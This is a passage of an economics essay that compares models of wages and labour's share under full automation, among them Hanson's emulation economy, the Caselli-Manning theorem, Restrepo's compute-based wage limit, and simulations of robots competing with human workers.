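An emulated contract lawyer could borrow the price of a second computer brain to make a copy of herself. The copy would already be a qualified lawyer and would repay the loan from her fees. The original would agree to this if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. She could keep making copies as long as fees stayed above the minimum she would accept for a copy. Most lawyers may find the idea repugnant, but a few who don't could fill the whole market. The fee for a contract would then fall to nearly the lowest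 that any one capable emulation would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that emulation.

Selection pushes the minimum down further. The emulations who copy themselves most are those who value life even when it is hard, and lenders look for them because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects emulations to give up any spending that doesn't make them more productive. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because a family of copies that multiplied recklessly would eventually lose its wealth.

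Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society in detail. "Em" is short for emulation. In the *Introduction*, most ems work at least half of their waking hours and can barely pay for the computer hardware, energy, cooling, space and communication lines they need to exist. They need not suffer hunger or illness, because most live in virtual reality, which is cheap to make pleasant. According to a review on Bayesian Investor, most ems are too comfortable to deserve charity on grounds of poverty.

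Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage covers the cost of running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the work. The training share is small because one em trains and many copies benefit. If training a lawyer costs £1 million and a firm makes 10,000 copies, each copy needs to recover only £100. Talent is also no longer scarce, so blue-collar and white-collar jobs pay the same. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson says employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

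In *Future Wealth Inequity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects ems' wealth to become as unequal as the sizes of cities, even if their wages are equal, because an em who hoards money can go on living and investing indefinitely. When he wrote, the richest person alive had about $75 billion, or 0.04 per cent of the world's wealth. If fortunes were distributed like city sizes, with the second largest half the size of the largest and the third largest a third, the richest would have about 4 per cent.

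### What people live on

Human workers would earn little in this economy because they would have to compete with ems whose upkeep costs far less than a person's food and housing. In the 2008 essay, Hanson says human wages could still rise if there are some jobs machines can't do, such as serving and entertaining rich people who want a real human being. If machines can do every job, most people could not live on their wages.

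In either case, most income would come from owning things. Owners of real estate, and of businesses that build or supply machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and Hanson thinks "any small part of this wealth" would be enough for people to live comfortably somewhere. In *The Age of Em*, people are retired and live on their investments, far from the em cities. People as a group can start out rich because they own everything the em economy grows from.

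This claim is about people collectively, but Hanson's 1994 essay argues that the effect on individuals would depend on what they own. Someone with widely spread assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, would gain more from the growth in total wealth than they lost in wages, while someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose. He suggested that people sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares in funds, or save more if they can't, and that governments could tax emulations to compensate the losers. In the MIT interview he recommends ensuring that everyone has assets or insurance before the transition, which he thinks could take as little as five years.

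If the missing 23 per cent is land rent, "a small part" is also an unreliable guide to how comfortably people would live. A reader objected on Econlib (2011) that the rent on the land a person needs for basic subsistence would rise exorbitantly. Hanson's closest answer is that ems would crowd into a few dense cities, where almost no human could afford the rent, and leave the rest of the Earth to people "at least for a while". A house in the countryside may then stay cheap for some time, but a retired person with a fixed sum of money would depend on ems continuing to have no use for the land.

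### Counting emulations as people

Hanson once summed up his forecast by saying that humans might keep a high standard of living, while most creatures descended from us would live near subsistence. Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason, agreed with the economics but thought the wording was perverse. On Econlib (2011), he rephrased it as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who argued that they keep wages at subsistence. Caplan wrote that if robots have no minds, they no more consume their wages than his toaster eats bread, and the future is extremely bright.

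All the usual measures of distribution depend on whether machine workers count as property or as people. In Hanson's numbers, payments for labour come to a quarter of output. If machine workers are property, these payments are a return on capital and labour's share is close to zero. If they are people who pay for their own hardware, the payments are wages and labour's share is 25 per cent. Even total output changes, because statisticians count electricity as consumption when a person buys it but subtract it as a cost when a firm's machine uses it.

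Counting emulations as people changes measured inequality the most. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Among the humans in this example it is 0. If emulations keep their wages, count as people and outnumber humans nine to one, humans are a tenth of the population but receive three quarters of the income, and the coefficient is 0.65. As emulations multiply, the coefficient approaches 0.75, although no human has become poorer. Counting emulations also changes how policies look. Hanson noted in 1994 that, if every copy counts, his proposed tax on emulations would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

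ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* corrected Caplan's slogan to Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which it identified as Karl Marx's view of the future. The corrected version describes Hanson's model more accurately, because a person without capital faces the same wage as a robot but has a body that costs much more to maintain.

### The exchange with Caplan

Caplan published ten criticisms of *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, and classed six of them as complaints about language or emphasis. One of the six is still useful for understanding the forecast. Caplan objects to Hanson calling humans in the em era "marginalized", because if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, however few of them ran companies. Hanson says he took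 the word from people who had heard his talks and disliked the idea that humans would no longer be at the centre of things, even as owners.

They differ more on growth. In the book, Hanson settles on an economy that doubles every month, compared with every 18 months in his 2001 model. He argues that existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, which suggests that factories could copy themselves within weeks or months. He also extrapolates from past growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since the rise of industry. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

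Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning alone could slow such growth, as could shortages of natural resources or any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and to industry, and that a city or nation able to dominate the world by removing its obstacles would have a strong reason to remove them. In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan said that a monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and put the odds of it at one in a million at best if ems arrive.

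Caplan has good reason to doubt the estimate of a month. Two or three past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and a printer that makes half of its parts still needs the other half. But the fall in wages does not depend on fast growth, because Hanson's wage formula contains only the interest rate and the price of computers, not output. If ems only doubled growth, to 8.6 per cent a year, and computer prices kept halving every two years, the wage would still fall to about a thirty-second of its starting level after ten years. Income from a fixed fraction of capital would grow to 2.4 times its starting level, instead of 90 times. So if Caplan is right about bottlenecks, people with few assets would be worse off than Hanson thinks, because there would be much less growth to compensate them. They would be safer only if the bottlenecks also stopped machine workers from getting cheaper.

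The longest part of the argument was about slavery. Caplan expects whoever makes the copies to choose the most docile people they can find and to own the resulting ems. He argues that an em, unlike a worker today, could not quit if an employer hurt it, and he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked fast under threat of execution. Hanson answered that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and hardly anyone believes that torture would make them more productive. Caplan rejected the research on motivation because it covers workers who are free to leave.

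Hanson challenged Caplan to check random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted Caplan's verdicts and put the figure at 63 per cent, or 31 per cent without the objections that assume ems are literally robot-like.

Whether ems are enslaved or free makes little difference to human wages, because both cost about the same to run and people have to compete with either. In 2008 Hanson listed legal slaves, free minds renting their bodies and free minds in debt among the possibilities, and expected much the same economy from each. Slavery does affect who accumulates wealth. Caplan thinks people would own everything and ems nothing. Hanson expects some ems to save and invest, so that the fraction of income under human control slowly falls even if nobody takes anything from the human owners. Caplan thinks free ems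 probably would take from them.

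## What can keep wages up under full automation

In Hanson's main example, wages collapse while output soars. Growth theory usually predicts a better outcome for workers. When technology makes machines more profitable, investors build more of them until the return falls back to the going rate. The rest of the gain goes to whatever investors cannot build more of, which until now has mostly been human labor.

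### Caselli and Manning's theorem

Caselli and Manning (2017) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Robot Arithmetic*. They assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and an interest rate that new technology does not change. They compare the economy before and after an improvement in technology, once investors have finished adjusting the stock of machines.

With one good and one type of worker, the proof is short. Write F(L, K, θ) for the output of L workers with K machines when the state of technology is θ. A machine costs one unit of output, so it has to earn the interest rate r plus the fraction δ that wears out each year. Workers receive the rest:

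w × L = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ) × K

Now let technology improve slightly. The wage bill changes by

L × change in w = extra output from the same workers and machines + (marginal product of capital − (r + δ)) × change in K

The second term is zero because investors add machines until their marginal product equals r + δ. So workers receive all the extra output, even if the new technology improves only the machines.

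This greatly changes the outcome of the earlier example of 100 workers with 100 machines, in which a new method cut labour's share to one third and the wage from 2 to 1.33. The same method raises each machine's earnings from 1 to 2.67, which strongly encourages people to build more. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the rental rate falls back to 1 once there are about 1,900 machines, and by then the wage is 9.5, though labour's share is still one third. The theorem does not cover how long it takes to save up for the extra 1,800 machines, or how workers live in the meantime.

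Caselli and Manning prove three results for an economy with many goods and many types of worker.

- The average real wage rises if investment goods do not become dearer relative to consumption goods.
- At least one type of worker gains, whatever happens to those prices.
- All workers gain if they can move freely between occupations. Wage differences between occupations then only compensate for things like training or unpleasant work, so all wages rise or fall together.

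The condition in the first result matters because more expensive machines can reduce the income of the people who work with them. Suppose a new technology makes machines more useful for producing consumer goods, but no easier to build. Their price rises, and the average wage can fall even though the workers who build them gain. In most data, investment goods have been getting cheaper. If that continues, workers as a group gain, and the government could compensate those who lose by taxing those who gain, without taxing machines.

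As Caselli and Manning acknowledge, the theorem doesn't settle what happens under full automation, because it relies on people being scarce. If robots were identical to people, or better, the economy could always produce more labour. Their equations then give a wage of zero, but also a price of zero for every good, which Caselli and Manning describe as total abundance. Reaching that point would take time, and their method cannot describe the transition.

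### What a worker is worth in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts where that theorem stops. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do every task with some finite amount of compute, and that the economy's compute grows without limit. Compute here includes the energy and equipment that machines need for physical work. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute it takes to match one person. Output depends on all the tasks together, with constant returns to scale, and competition pays each input its marginal product.

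Restrepo divides tasks into bottleneck and supplementary ones. A bottleneck task has to expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and defending a country. Supplementary tasks can stay limited in both amount and value while output grows forever. He suggests that these include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

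The second category, supplementary work, is narrower than it looks. By Restrepo's definition, work is supplementary only if people eventually stop paying more for it, however rich they become. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode in which the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the model, Benzell takes supplementary tasks to be those with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. But in the CES formula, the value of a fixed amount of work rises with output to the power 1/σ, so it grows without limit at any finite σ, and such tasks are still bottlenecks by Restrepo's definition.

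Machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. If people alone did one of these tasks, its supply would be fixed, so its value would keep rising until the task was worth more than the compute needed to do it. Moving compute to it from other uses would then create more value.

A small example shows the effect on wages. There are 100 people, each able to do either of two tasks. Output is the square root of X₁ × X₂, so both tasks are bottlenecks. Doing one person's work takes 1 unit of compute at the easy task and 4 units at the hard one.

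| Compute | Output | Earnings of one unit of compute | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1% |

Computers first take over the easy task, and people move to the hard one. Between 100 and 400 units of compute, the wage doubles, because the hard work becomes more valuable as more of the easy work gets done. At 400 units, the 4 units of compute that could replace a person cost 0.25 each, or 1 in total, which equals the person's wage. Beyond 400 units, additional compute goes to both tasks and the wage stops rising.

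Beyond this point, output is simply 0.25 × (Q + 4 × 100). Each person counts as 4 more units of compute. Before, compute and labour multiplied each other's usefulness, but now they only add up. Restrepo shows that the same thing happens with any production function that meets his assumptions. If all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (Q + compute needed to replace all workers)

wage = A × α

A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, and α is the compute needed for the hardest task the worker can do. People specialise in that task because it saves the most compute. Those who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than A × α, because replacing them would save money if they earned more.

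Labour's share of income falls to zero in Restrepo's model because the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second. Eight billion brains perform 8,000 to 800,000 times as many, so compute would have to double another 13 to 20 times to match them. This comparison is rough, because a machine may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

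Wages settle at a constant level in Restrepo's model but keep falling in Hanson's, because Hanson's exponents imply an unnamed input in fixed supply, so each machine earns less as the number of machines grows. In Restrepo's model no other input is scarce, so each unit of compute keeps earning A however many units there are.

Restrepo's description of wages as decoupled from growth is true only if technology stands still. When he lets AGI do scientific research, better technology raises the output of every unit of compute and, by his equations, raises wages in the same proportion. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and his parameter for how quickly new ideas get harder to find is 2, output eventually grows by 30 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent. Labour's share of income still falls to zero because output grows faster than wages.

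### The no-AGI zone

In the example, the wage ends up twice as high as in an economy without compute. Restrepo proves that total wages can never end up lower than they would be in such an economy.

Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone", where they worked exactly as people did before. With constant returns, a small economy produces as much per person as a large one, so each of them would produce 0.5, the old wage. The rest of the economy would lose what they produce now, which equals their current wage. If that wage were below 0.5, the move would raise total output. That is impossible because a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the average wage must be at least 0.5. A particular group can still earn less than before if its skills have lost value.

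The argument works only if the people in the zone need nothing that is in demand elsewhere in the economy. Benzell compares it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make a knife, and objects that a powerful AI might need the wood first. He adds that investors may stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, a possibility the model leaves out. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if production needs another finite input. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its case on such inputs.

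He replies first that AGI would help to expand the supply of things like land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would rise, and people own land just as they own their labour. This second reply is a weak defence of wages, because everyone owns their own labour but many people own no land.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

The table shows what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition. Firms know how to automate every task, but compute is so scarce that they don't automate a task until it is worth the compute. They automate the tasks that need the most compute last. If more compute in one task raises the value of human work in the others, total wages rise smoothly. A group of workers may earn less for a while as machines take over one of its tasks, but its wage recovers once the workers have moved to another task.

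In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Suppose that, in the example, nobody discovers how to automate the hard task until there are 4,000 units of compute. Just before the discovery, people do all the hard work, output is 632 and the wage is 3.16. The discovery immediately raises output by 74 per cent, to 1,100, and cuts the wage by 68 per cent, to 1.

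People earned so much before the discovery because only they could do essential work. In this kind of transition, every group loses this premium once machines can do its last task. Wages collapse for a similar reason in Korinek and Suh's model, where capital is already abundant by the time machines can do the last few tasks.

Both 3.16 and 1 are above 0.5, so Restrepo's guarantee holds even as people lose two thirds of their pay. This supports a criticism that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) made in *Discussion*, the published response to his paper. His proof compares full automation with no automation, but people today already work alongside many machines, so Thompson and colleagues think it unclear whether workers would gain from further automation. They also warn that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and that owners of AI might become powerful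 enough to stop paying workers their marginal product.

They expect a lack of compute to hold back the automation of some tasks, and a lack of algorithms to hold back others. The transition could also be slow. They cite a study of computer vision which found that employing people would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance relative to price fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013.

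Those figures are old, and chips designed for parallel computing, which AI relies on, kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can also make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues cite another estimate that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing. But if compute stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling. In the example, workers would keep their 9 per cent if there were never more than 4,000 units.

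### Does comparative advantage guarantee good wages?

A worker has a comparative advantage in the task where machines outperform them by the smallest proportion. Every worker has one unless machines lead by the same proportion at everything. Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at all of them, provided that something specific to AI, such as compute, limits how much AI there is.

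In Smith's example, an AI using a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it produces $1,000 less there than it would in engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job.

This argument is sound but incomplete, and Restrepo's model includes it. People in the two-task example do the hard task because machines have a smaller lead there. But the model also limits what people can charge. In Smith's example, a gigaflop does the work of five human doctors and earns $2,000 in engineering, so a human doctor can charge at most a fifth of that, or $400. A gigaflop earns $2,000 in engineering only while compute is scarce. As AI engineers multiply, the value of one more falls, and once it drops below $1,000, the next gigaflop goes to medicine and the doctor's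 limit falls to $200.

Smith rejects this last step. He holds that as AI makes society richer, demand for AI rises too, so the value of its best use goes up "without limit". In Restrepo's model, with technology fixed, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and then settles at A. Smith is right that it never reaches zero, but a value that settles at A gives people a steady wage rather than a growing one. He also expects that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They could afford it, but they would have no reason to pay that much if a machine offered an equally good appointment for much less.

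Comparative advantage guarantees that people earn at least as much as they could by working only with each other, provided they have the same land and materials in both cases. How much more they earn depends on how much the machines' lead varies between tasks. In the two-task example, the wage is 1 because the hard task takes four times as much compute as the easy one. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for both tasks, the wage stays at 1. If they halve it for the hard task only, the wage falls to 0.71. If both tasks take the same amount of compute, the wage is 0.5, the same as in the no-AGI zone, whether machines are slightly better than people or a thousand times better.

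So we can infer little from comparative advantage alone about how well people would live. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people's wages can collapse even when they have a comparative advantage, as happens in the jagged transition. Dillon adds in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above some minimum. Leontief's horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply.

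Smith explains that horses and cars competed for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. He accepts that AI could compete with people for energy and land in the same way, so he supports some limit on how much energy and land data centres may use. His argument has the same weakness as the no-AGI zone.

### Services that only people can provide

Restrepo's limit on wages depends on the assumption that enough compute can replace anybody. For some services this may be false by definition, because customers are partly paying for a person. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, calls these "preference limits" on automation. He also expects "moral limits", where society wants a human being to exercise moral judgement.

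Restrepo thinks sufficiently good machines would overcome such preferences. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". On this view, the human touch only increases the compute needed to replace someone. Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of professional sport, where human struggle is much of what the audience pays for. Patients mainly want to get well, so a better AI doctor can win them over, but a faster machine can't replace a runner when the audience wants to watch people compete.

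If no amount of compute can replace a worker, compute no longer limits that worker's wages. Wages then depend on how much more customers are willing to pay for the work as they get richer.

| Type of human work | Long-run wage, with technology fixed | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, and compute can replace it | Equals the value of the compute it saves | Falls to zero |
| Supplementary, and compute can replace it | Below the value of that compute | Falls to zero |
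| Irreplaceable, but its value levels off | Levels off | Falls to zero |
| Irreplaceable, and its value keeps rising | Keeps rising | Falls, stays constant or rises, depending on σ |

The last row covers Hanson's human-only jobs and a result of Bara's. If machines cannot do one essential kind of work, and production is Cobb-Douglas, labour's share settles at the exponent on that work. Bara has physical work in mind, because movement and perception are much harder for computers than mathematics is. But work that is very hard, though possible, to automate belongs in the first two rows. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work. If compute grows by 22 per cent a year, it makes up that difference in about 80 years, or in about 23 if it doubles every year. Once the difference is made up, labour's share drops from a half to zero.

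Work that only people can do by definition is more secure, and even a mild taste for it can in principle give labour nearly all income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, illustrates this with people whose satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Services can never add more than a tenth as much satisfaction as goods can. But people get tired of goods as they accumulate. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10, because by then another unit of goods is worth almost nothing.

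Most growth models rule this out. They treat consumption and machinery as one product, so machines that can build machines without people can also supply everything people want. They also assume that as people get richer, they buy more of everything in the same proportions. Thompson and colleagues criticize Restrepo's model for this second assumption, because people spend a growing fraction of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

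Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend most of their income on songs, but Mongolians now spend it on cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. AI could invent new goods much faster.

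Enjoying human services also takes time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not go to a concert by human musicians even when it is free. Land, natural beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and could absorb the extra spending instead of labour. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector currently makes up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6 per cent.

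In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) is more hopeful. He expects spending and jobs to move to what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three quarters of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services. In American survey data, the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, but 21 per cent more for an AI-generated one.

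The experiment shows that people care who made a thing, at least for art, where much of the appeal is in owning something others can't have. The spending data are weaker evidence, because no machine could teach or nurse, so families had to hire people whether they valued the person or only the result. Trammell's reply, in a comment on Imas's essay, is also hard to answer. The rich have spent more than the poor on human-made goods and services since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers.

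Much of this dispute is about labour's share of income. Imas accepts that the share may fall, and argues only that it will remain substantial. Trammell doesn't take a position on whether wages will rise. If human services and machine-made goods have an elasticity of substitution of 2, an economy that becomes 100 times richer pays ten times as much for an hour of human service, while labour's share falls to about a tenth of its former level. Those wages could still be very unequal. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers might earn most of labour's income, while everyone else's pay keeps shrinking relative to output.

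## What can make wages fall under full automation

Even when customers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work, new technology can lower wages in a competitive economy only if some other input becomes more expensive. That input may be equipment, which takes time to build, or borrowed money, or land. Firms can still use the methods they used before machine workers arrived. If people became cheaper to hire while equipment, loans and land cost the same as before, anyone could use the old methods at a profit, and competition for workers would push the wage back up. In Caselli and Manning's theorem, the average wage can't fall because the assumptions rule out an increase in any of these three costs.

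### Equipment that lags behind

Robots need tools, buildings and roads, just as people do. The earlier economy of 100 workers and 100 machines produces 300 units and pays a wage of 2. If those machines are equipment of this kind, and we add 100 robots that can each do exactly what a worker does, every worker, human or robot, has half as much equipment. Output rises to 476, the wage falls to 1.59, and the return on each piece of equipment rises from 1 to 1.59. With 900 robots, the wage would fall to 0.93, but it would return to 2 if the stock of equipment also grew tenfold.

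In Epoch AI's essay on subsistence wages, Matthew Barnett thinks such a shortage is plausible soon after AGI arrives. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and years to get permits.

Robots that are less perfect substitutes for people also make human work more valuable, which offsets part of the loss. Write V for the combined labour of people and robots, σ for the elasticity of substitution between the two, and α for equipment's share of income. If production is Cobb-Douglas in equipment and V, and the amounts of equipment and human labour stay fixed, then

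wage = constant × V^(1/σ − α)

Adding robots lowers the wage if σ is above 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third. Doubling V raises the wage by 12 per cent if σ is 2, but lowers it by 11 per cent if σ is 6 and by 21 per cent if robots are perfect substitutes for workers.

The Cobb-Douglas assumption makes the threshold rather high. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) shows that, in general, σ has to exceed the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour, divided by α. A lower elasticity lowers the threshold because a shortage of equipment hurts more when it is harder to make up for with extra labour. With Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for that elasticity, the threshold is only 1.5 to 2.1.

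Nobody has directly estimated σ for robots and people. Berg and colleagues infer a value of about 2.1, close to the threshold, from American data on information technology. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a similar threshold and concludes that only an "empirically implausible" elasticity would make AI lower wages. That may be right for AI that does part of people's work, as past machines did, but a machine that can do everything a worker does is close to a perfect substitute.

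### How long the low wages last

The shortage of equipment that lowers wages also raises the return on equipment, which gives investors a reason to buy more until the shortage ends. Berg and colleagues simulate how long that takes. In their model, only capitalists save, robots gradually become three times as productive, σ is 2.5, and the elasticity between equipment and labour is 0.5.

At first, investors put their money into robots, which makes the shortage of equipment worse. The stock of equipment shrinks by 4 per cent in five years and takes 14 years to recover. The wage stays below its starting level for 20 years. In the long run it rises by 24 per cent, while output rises by 71 per cent and labour's share of output falls from 61 to 44 per cent. The government could keep workers' incomes from falling during those 20 years by taxing away about a third of capitalists' extra income.

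The wage takes longer to recover in a second version of the model, 27 years instead of 20, even though robots compete for only about half of human work and people can switch freely to the other half. Recovery is slower because robots raise the return on equipment by less and so attract less investment in it. The table shows the largest fall in the wage and the number of years it stays below its starting level.

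| Assumptions in the second version | σ = 2.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | −5.3%, 27 years | −20.6%, 38 years |
| Elasticity between equipment and labour of 1 instead of 0.5 | no fall | −14.8%, 51 years |
| Investment in robots and equipment responds much faster | −7.9%, 21 years | −36.0%, 24 years |
| Combination with the shortest low-wage phase | −1.4%, 12 years | −15.6%, 24 years |

Faster investment makes the fall in wages deeper but shorter, because both the robots and the equipment that ends the shortage arrive sooner. A higher σ makes both the fall and the eventual gain larger. The wage ends up 20 per cent higher at σ = 2.5 and 71 per cent higher at σ = 5. At σ = 10, even a much smaller improvement in robots keeps wages down for 142 years, which is longer than a human lifetime.

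In another version of the model, robots replace only low-skilled workers and make skilled workers more productive. The low-skilled wage falls by 26 to 56 per cent even in the long run, while the skilled wage rises by 56 to 157 per cent.

Whether equipment catches up depends on who saves. Berg and colleagues contrast their results with models by Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors, in which young workers do all the saving. In these models, robots lower wages, which reduces saving, and the economy can shrink from one generation to the next. In rich countries, much of saving comes from profits and the wealthy, so the recovery in Berg and colleagues' model seems more realistic, at least while robots remain imperfect substitutes for workers.

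### A return on capital that stays high

If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage can fall permanently even if equipment never lags behind. Hoon shows this in a chapter for a book with Edmund Phelps and others, by assuming that owners can instantly turn equipment into robots and back.

Suppose a robot costs as much as a piece of equipment. In the economy of 100 workers, owners convert equipment into robots until both earn the same, which happens when they have converted a third of it. The 100 workers and 33 robots now share about 67 pieces of equipment, so the wage drops from 2 to 1.59 and the rental rate rises from 1 to 1.59. Owners then divide all new savings between robots and equipment in the same proportion. Equipment per worker, counting robots as workers, stays the same, and so do the wage and the rental rate, however much capital accumulates.

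In Solow's model, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates because workers are scarce. Under full automation, new equipment comes with robots to operate it, so the return does not fall. Output and consumption keep growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

The wage in such an economy depends on what a robot costs relative to equipment. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell derives a formula that is equivalent to

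wage = A × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) × p^α

where p is the price of a robot in pieces of equipment. With A = 3 and α = 1/3, it gives the following results.

| Price of a robot, in pieces of equipment | Earnings of a piece of equipment | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 1/8 | 6.35 | 0.79 |

Each time the price of a robot falls to an eighth of its previous level, the wage halves and the earnings of equipment quadruple. At a price of 8, nobody builds robots until capital has accumulated, as in Trammell and Korinek's robot example. Here, building starts at four pieces of equipment per worker, and the wage stops rising at 3.17. At a price of 2, robots change nothing. Perfect substitutes therefore lower wages only if they are cheap compared with the tools that people and robots both use. Trammell points out that an advance that makes robots and equipment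 cheaper in the same proportion leaves the wage unchanged.

Hoon finds that wages do better in two other cases. In the first, robots raise each person's productivity instead of replacing anyone, as when software searches medical databases for a doctor, and wages eventually grow without any further invention. In the second, production also needs factory buildings, which owners can't convert into robots. The arrival of robots then encourages investment in buildings, which raises wages again.

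### Hanson's model with constant returns

The same reasoning reconciles Hanson with Caselli and Manning. In Hanson's main example, the exponents add up to 0.77, the interest rate is constant, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. Now let the exponents add up to one, with half for ordinary capital (β = 0.5, as in Hanson's paper) and half for labour and computers together, and let general technology stand still. Competition then implies

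wage^(1 − β) × (interest rate)^β = constant

If the interest rate doesn't change, neither can the wage, which is what Caselli and Manning's theorem would lead us to expect. But cheaper computers make machine workers a better investment, and with constant returns to scale the economy can absorb any number of them, so the interest rate rises. If the computer price P drops once and then stays put, a machine worker earns the interest rate times P, and so

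wage = constant × P^β

interest rate = constant × P^(−(1 − β))

When the price falls to a quarter, the wage halves and the interest rate doubles, for example from 5 to 10 per cent. In Hanson's original version, the wage would fall to a quarter and the interest rate would stay at 5 per cent.

If computer prices keep halving every two years, the income from a machine worker also has to cover its loss of resale value. After ten years the wage is about 8 per cent of its starting level, compared with 3 per cent in the original version, and the interest rate has risen to 64 per cent. Over a longer period, general technology would have to improve by more than 17 per cent a year to stop wages falling.

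Caselli and Manning therefore differ from this version of Hanson's model only in assuming that people will supply any amount of capital at the old interest rate. That assumption is reasonable when new investment runs into diminishing returns, because the return then falls to that rate. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the return doesn't fall, and savers grow richer. Faster growth also raises the return that savers demand, so a high interest rate and fast growth can persist together. In Berg and colleagues' simulation of perfect substitutes, the economy grows for ever and the wage ends up 13.4 per cent lower.

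An interest rate of 64 per cent is an implausible forecast, mainly because computer prices can't keep halving relative to other prices. If AI lowers the cost of building factories by as much, the wage stops falling.

### Land and other fixed inputs

In Hanson's original version, wages fall without a rise in the interest rate because an unnamed input is in fixed supply. If that input is land, T, the production function is

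Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^t

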